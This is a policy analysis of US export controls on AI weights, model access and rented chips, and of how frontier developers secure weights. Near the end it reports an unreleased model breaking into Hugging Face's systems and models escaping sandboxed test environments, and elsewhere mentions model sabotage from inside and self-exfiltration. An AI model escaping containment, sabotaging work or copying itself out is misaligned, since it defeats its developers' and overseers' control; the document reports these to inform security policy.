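The letter treated access to a running model as an export. Technically, that is very different from sending someone the weights, because a customer who asks Claude a question receives only text. Renting chips is different again, because the customer gets computing power but no model. The American government has tried to control all three:

| What a foreign customer gets | What the provider can do afterwards | American control |
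|---|---|---|
| Time on rented chips | End the rental | The rule of November 2026, above a size threshold |
| Answers from a running model | Refuse requests, watch for misuse, close the account | The letter of June 2026, for 18 days |
| A copy of the weights | Almost nothing | ECCN 4E091, never enforced |

A control on weights has to be in place before the transfer, because afterwards the recipient already has them. A developer that controls access can still restrict it after people have started using the model. If it discovers misuse, it can repair the safeguards or switch the model off for everyone, which leaves hostile users with only the answers they have already saved.

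The two controls also address different dangers. The reported worry in June was that someone could trick the model into finding software flaws. An attacker needs only access to the model to do that, so a control on weights alone would not have prevented it. An access control could also have hindered distillation, if Anthropic had been able to enforce it, because distillers collect their training data by querying the model. But nationality is a poor way to identify dangerous users. The licence requirement covered a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal, though both would have lost the model in the general shutdown.

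The letter departed from BIS's long-standing legal guidance to companies. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued advisory opinions saying that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the agency's website and that companies had widely relied on them. The Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, would also give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would hardly be necessary if the agency already had that power.

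Any foreign user of a powerful cloud-based AI tool might need a licence under the letter's reasoning. Mayer Brown also suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with the offensive hacking these particular models could produce. Because the government ended the directive after 18 days, a court may never decide which reading is right, or whether either is lawful.

### The removal of ECCN 4E091

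The 19 November 2026 rule that restricted rented computing power also deleted the classification for model weights. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the repeal largely as a formality. BIS states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the new text formalises the rescission announced in May 2025.

The rule changed little in practice on the day, because no company had been applying for licences under 4E091. But it also removed the provisions that had connected weights to chips. According to Holland & Knight, these included American jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on American chips, and the validated end-user programme for data centres, which had contained the security conditions.

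BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over the chips themselves, as Morrison Foerster points out. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology is still subject to American export law wherever it goes, but a model is no longer subject to that law just because someone trained it on such a chip.

In the same rule, BIS gives theft as one reason for restricting rented chips. It worries that rivals could use large amounts of computing power to build models that support cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft". BIS tightened control over chips that might aid theft, but removed the only classification for model weights, which a thief might want.

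The new licence requirement for chips bound for Brazil doesn't apply to American companies if the exporter reports the shipments, and no classification covers the weights of their models. An American company could therefore run its newest model on its own chips in Brazil without a licence for either, provided it didn't sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and no other restriction applied. It would not have to meet the Diffusion Rule's security conditions.

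The government could still intervene. The Export Control Reform Act remains in force and, according to GAO, authorises the president to regulate exports of technology and certain high-risk activities of Americans. BIS could send another letter under the same two powers it used in June. According to WilmerHale, the November rule also lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places. That power is part of the new data-centre controls, so BIS will probably use it more for chips than for models.

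Mayer Brown proposes a more orderly alternative. BIS has a temporary classification, 0Y521, for newly important items that don't yet have a permanent place on the control list. BIS could use this classification to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so every developer would know where the limit was.

Officials can issue a letter much faster than a rule, so they can respond to a danger discovered that week. But a company can't plan a data centre around requirements it hasn't seen, and it won't spend years improving security to meet them. A published rule is much more useful for getting developers to protect weights before they become dangerous, even if officials have to update it often.

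### What a licence can stop

A licence requirement works only on companies that want to obey the law. It could stop an American developer from selling its weights to a foreign government or placing them in a poorly protected foreign data centre. But a weights control without security conditions does almost nothing to prevent spies from stealing the weights, which is the most serious threat to a lead over China.

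Export controls on model weights could help prosecutors punish an insider. If an engineer took controlled weights to China, prosecutors could try to show that he had deliberately exported them without a licence. They wouldn't need the proof about the Chinese government that was missing in Linwei Ding's case. But trade-secret law already covers much of the same conduct.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap, because the Diffusion Rule left them out and the June letter concerned only Anthropic. How much this matters depends on how close they are to the closed models in the ability that worries the government. There is unusually direct evidence on hacking. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored access, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. British and American government institutes tested it against leading closed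 models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component that the model exploited to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

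The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. A thief with the weights could also remove the safeguards, which makes the comparison fair for assessing theft.

These results suggest that in July, keeping the best closed models from hostile users still denied them a substantial advantage, especially in turning newly found flaws into working attacks. It did less to prevent intrusions into weakly defended networks, which Kimi K3 could sometimes complete on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing, so a licence requirement for any particular model would lose much of its value over time.

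The Diffusion Rule could also have done little about foreign open models such as Kimi K3. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Unemployment Labs found, and used more than 10^26 operations, the rule would have given the United States jurisdiction over the weights while Moonshot kept them private. The United States would have had little chance of enforcing the rule in Beijing, and the control would no longer have applied once Moonshot published the weights. American developers could then also have exported any closed model trained with less compute than Kimi K3.

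### Allies and other suppliers

In the June shutdown, businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that this demonstrated a risk of depending on American AI that had previously been theoretical. They expect access to frontier models to become part of national cyber defence, because the abilities that help hackers also help defenders find and repair flaws. An ally that loses access may be more exposed to the hackers the control was meant to stop.

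But few allies could replace American models with their own. The cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. At the lower rate, a country that can barely afford to train a frontier model today would need eight times as much money three years from now to keep up.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share capacity with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, so if allies follow this advice, an American policy meant to protect a lead over China could increase demand for Chinese models.

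Nobody has yet shown that allies switched suppliers because of the June letter, and 18 days was too short for most organisations to do so. *Sovereign by necessity?* is a draft, published without peer review because events were moving quickly, and its account of what allies will do rests mainly on their incentives. Those incentives are real, though, because a hospital or power company that has to keep working can't rely entirely on a service that a foreign government may switch off overnight, even if it never does so again.

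The Diffusion Rule might have caused less of this problem than the letter did. It would have put second-tier countries at a disadvantage, and they resented it, but they would have known the conditions in advance. The rule also controlled copies of the weights but did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet, so a Brazilian company could have kept its subscription.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

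The United States has tried before to keep valuable digital files from crossing its borders. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies such as Netscape sold a strong version of their products at home and a weak one abroad, with secret keys only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student took eight days to find one by trying values on computers he could use at work and at university.

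Strong encryption left the United States despite export controls. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully export. Volunteers abroad later scanned printed code to recreate a newer version.

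President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Executive Order 13026, which made the move, is still among the legal authorities cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's Diffusion Rule. The order justified controlling encryption software because of what the software does rather than the information it contains. The same argument could apply to model weights, since they are useful mainly for running a model rather than for reading.

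The encryption precedent supports several objections to controls on weights. Licensing restrained established companies, while other people spread copies without a licence. Foreign customers had a reason to buy from suppliers outside the United States. The controls also harmed people they were meant to protect. Weak export-grade encryption remained in use for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on it. The June shutdown did similar harm, because it took hacking tools away from defenders too.

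In other respects weights are easier to control. Zimmermann could write PGP by himself using published methods, while a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large team. Nobody can smuggle the weights out as a book, because a 2.8-terabyte file would fill more than a billion pages. Foreign programmers could write equally good replacements for American encryption software in months, but the July tests found a wide gap between the best closed models and the best open one.

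The US government can control closed model weights through the small group of developers that supply them. It never had this option with encryption, because any good programmer could become a supplier. But the control lasts only as long as the developers keep their weights from being stolen, and a licence requirement by itself gives them little reason to improve their security.

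## Security duties on AI developers and how well they are met

Developers of closed models mostly decide for themselves how well to protect the weights. The leading companies have published safety policies with security promises, and California and the EU expect developers to describe their precautions. The companies list many protective measures but are often vague about which attackers those measures should stop, and they let few outsiders check the measures.

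### What the companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats the security of model weights as a standard component. Such policies usually make "if-then" commitments, in which the developer commits to adding stronger safeguards against misuse and theft if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

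The table compares the three developers that describe their current security arrangements in most detail.

| Developer | Protection | What triggers it | Attackers it isn't designed to stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least its "ASL-3" protections | Ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state | A yearly outside review of procedures, and outside review of some risk reports |
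| Google DeepMind | An enhanced SL2, SL3 or SL4 | Dangerous abilities, or the ability to speed up or automate AI research | States, at the enhanced SL2 | Internal governance bodies and security tests |
| OpenAI | Encryption, approval by several people, logging and limits on outgoing traffic | Coverage by Californian or EU law | None named | Security tests, SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification |

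Meta and xAI also replaced their policies in 2026. In their 2025 policies, Meta promised to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it from hacking, and xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker. Meta announced a stricter version of its policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Its own staff then applied that version to the Muse Spark model and concluded in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks enough for release. The safety evaluations in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) focus on how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives users or helps hackers.

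The companies' triggers in the table are based on how much harm someone could do with a stolen model, which makes sense for preventing terrorism. None of them is based on the loss of a national lead, but a general-purpose model could be very valuable to a rival state before it sets off any of them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are sets of safeguards, and ASL-3 is the third. In October 2024, the company published non-binding plans for the security part of ASL-3, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would no longer have permanent access to the weights. To get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible, they would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The plans also included decoy files of fake weights to reveal intruders, and searches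 for listening devices.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and, the same month, narrowed the standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The threats the standard covers had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change excluded all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger behind the standard came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause this than theft, and that only a few employees could steal the model. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic's main worry was that the model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

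This reasoning doesn't apply to protecting a lead over China, where one disloyal employee could be enough to lose it. Linwei Ding probably wouldn't have counted as a sophisticated insider, since he uploaded files to his own cloud account for a year. But a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit someone more careful, or teach an employee to avoid detection.

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic says the original would have required new safeguards whenever a model passed certain thresholds. The new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the entire industry should do. In the July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy includes security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry, for models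 that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research.

The company would follow those recommendations on its own only if it had, or would soon have, a model capable of automating AI research and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would then delay development until it could argue strongly that the risk was under control, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that all those with similar models have contained the risk.

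Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" security projects for models that automate AI research. The projects aim for unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic had launched them by April 2026. It also intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff. But Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets, "not hard commitments", so it could miss them without breaking its policy.

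### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most specific about which level of protection suits each danger. For models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+". This level builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a response team on call at all hours.

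RAND would assign those attackers to SL3. Google DeepMind accepts a lower security level for models that could help people build weapons, partly because the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it from a well-protected lab. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that a crime syndicate steals the model and sells it to them or publishes it.

The company acknowledges that a powerful state might want the model for cyberattacks. It expects automated defences and other adaptation to limit the damage, and concludes that stronger security doesn't justify the harm to innovation. But government tests in July 2026 found that the best closed models were far better at hacking than an open Chinese one. A state that stole one of those closed models could use it before defenders had adapted.

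Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost as the team. It warns that an actor with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous abilities. This is the clearest link between chips and weights in any of the company policies, because a thief would need chips to run the stolen model's research.

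These levels are recommendations for all frontier developers, and Google DeepMind allows itself to do less. It may judge weaker security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It has also adopted the general goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures in the 2024 report. RAND published its detailed SL3 controls four months after this version of the framework, so the framework doesn't commit the company to them.

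### What OpenAI describes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capabilities. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

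OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. According to the framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, keeps detailed access logs, and limits how quickly staff can query the model's parameters through an interface. It also screens employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity.

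These are the right kinds of measures, but how well they work depends on details OpenAI doesn't give. "Multi-party approval", for example, could mean two colleagues who approve each other's requests out of habit, or two people from separate departments who examine every request. OpenAI also doesn't say what class of attacker it means to stop, so readers can't place the system on RAND's scale. It has good reasons to keep some details from attackers, but it could name that class without revealing how it would stop them.

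### Whether one company's security is worth much

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. If several companies have similar models, a thief can steal from the least secure one.

Suppose five developers have equally good models and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 41%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, that chance falls only to 34%. If all five reduce their own risk to 5%, it falls to 23%.

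The argument is persuasive for ordinary released models, since the best ones are similarly capable. It is much weaker for a developer whose unreleased model is well ahead of the others, because a thief can't get the same thing elsewhere. Companies can also use it as a convenient reason to wait. A legal requirement on all of them would remove that reason, along with the competitive disadvantage of slower research.

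### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they keep unreleased weights from unauthorised people inside or outside the company. In response, Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers weight protection. The law doesn't prescribe a level of security, so a developer could comply by honestly describing modest measures, much as it could under Biden's 2023 order.

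SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" also affects whether thefts come to light. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the definition covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the theft alone wouldn't qualify.

The EU goes further in specifying measures. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. METR's template for the Code's safety chapter, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), includes encrypting unreleased weights and designing security to withstand particular attackers. The Code calls for developers to specify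 which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including criminals and insiders. OpenAI's public document doesn't specify them, though it is only a summary of the framework that the Code requires.

These European rules apply to American companies that sell their models in the EU, so they could improve security in California too. But their aim is to prevent serious harm to the public, and a developer could reasonably meet that aim without being able to keep out the Chinese state.

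New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, so it can't yet have affected developers' security record. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. Outside audits could add the independent verification that disclosure lacks, provided the auditors have a demanding standard and enough access to test whether developers meet it.

### Leaks, break-ins and thefts

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case, as of December 2025, of anyone stealing a closed model's weights from its developer. Several well-known incidents were not thefts of this kind.

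In a leak, someone with permission to hold the weights passes them on. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model on request, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a model that the French company hadn't published. Nobody had to break into the developer's systems in either case, but both companies lost control of the leaked weights.

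An intruder can break into a company's systems without reaching the model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology, but hadn't reached the systems where the company built and kept its models. Ding stole files about chips and software, not weights.

In the most serious incident of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. OpenAI then changed several safety practices and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had also concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

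Nobody has reported that OpenAI lost weights in the incident. Two months earlier, the company had written that it ran models in sealed-off environments with outgoing connections restricted by default, yet models at OpenAI and other labs escaped such environments during tests. These escapes show that a control can fail in a particular case even when the developer has described it accurately in general terms. They aren't direct evidence about the servers that hold the weights, which may have much stronger protection.

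AI models that can break out of containment also create a new way for developers to lose control of model weights. Google DeepMind already says its security should prevent a model from copying itself out of the company. OpenAI says it now monitors Astra whenever it acts as an agent, including during training, and interrupts risky actions. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside organisations running higher-risk tests.

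### Why the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft. A state that steals a model for its own use has good reason to hide the theft. A developer that does notice may fear that disclosure would bring embarrassment, lawsuits or a loss of customers, and California's definition of a reportable critical incident doesn't cover a quiet theft.

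How much the silence tells us depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If p is the probability of a theft before considering the silence, and q the probability that the public would learn of it, then after no report the probability of a theft is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Suppose the probability that a theft has occurred is 50% before considering the lack of public reports. If one theft in five would become public, the lack of reports lowers that probability to 44%. If four in five would, it lowers it to 17%. These numbers are illustrative, but many of RAND's experts believed that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret. If so, the smaller reduction is closer to the case that matters for chip controls.

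The silence is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the model, extort money from the developer or publish the weights. The distillation campaigns also suggest that the Chinese developers behind them didn't have the weights of the latest Claude models, because a company with those weights could generate training data on its own chips and wouldn't need 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service that kept a model for itself, or theft from another American company.

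If developers reported security incidents more consistently, an absence of reports would be better evidence that none had occurred. *AI Security Priorities* calls for dedicated channels through which labs can report incidents and share lessons, and the House Homeland Security Committee also recommends more sharing of threat information. Confidential reporting would let officials learn more without making a developer's weaknesses public, though it wouldn't help with thefts that no one has detected.

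### What outside checks have shown

Almost no public evidence from independent tests shows whether attackers could steal a frontier model. OpenAI's SOC 2 audits examine whether the company's controls worked over a period of time, and its ISO 27001 certification confirms that it has a proper system for managing security risks. These checks can find careless practices, but they don't establish that a team with a state's resources would fail to reach the weights.

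Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". It must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. An oversight body, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a review of a risk report. Reviewers must have no financial ties to the company and must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic doesn't list computer security experience as a requirement, although the reports also cover security.

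Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. The company now guarantees access to at least 200 employees, because some details are too sensitive to circulate widely. Limiting circulation is good practice for protecting secrets, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a report is wrong.

Google DeepMind's arrangements depend even more on its own judgement. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level for dangerous models but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

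Public rankings can compare companies' policies, but they don't test security, so a company can earn a good overall grade and still have weights that a spy could copy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the best overall grade, partly because of its transparency and established safety policy, and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Political pressure for outside scrutiny grew in September 2026. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna sent letters to five developers, but a single member of Congress can't compel them to answer.

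Auditors also lack an agreed way to test security against the strongest attackers. *AI Security Priorities* ranks writing specifications for such tests as the second most cost-effective project in the field, though some of its authors sell test attacks of this kind. In a useful test, a skilled team would get the time, money and inside help that a given class of attacker would have, and would try to copy a decoy file from the servers that hold the weights.

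Even if ten independent attempts all failed, an auditor could be 95% confident only that each attempt had less than about a 26% chance of success. A leading cyber power can make far more than ten attempts.
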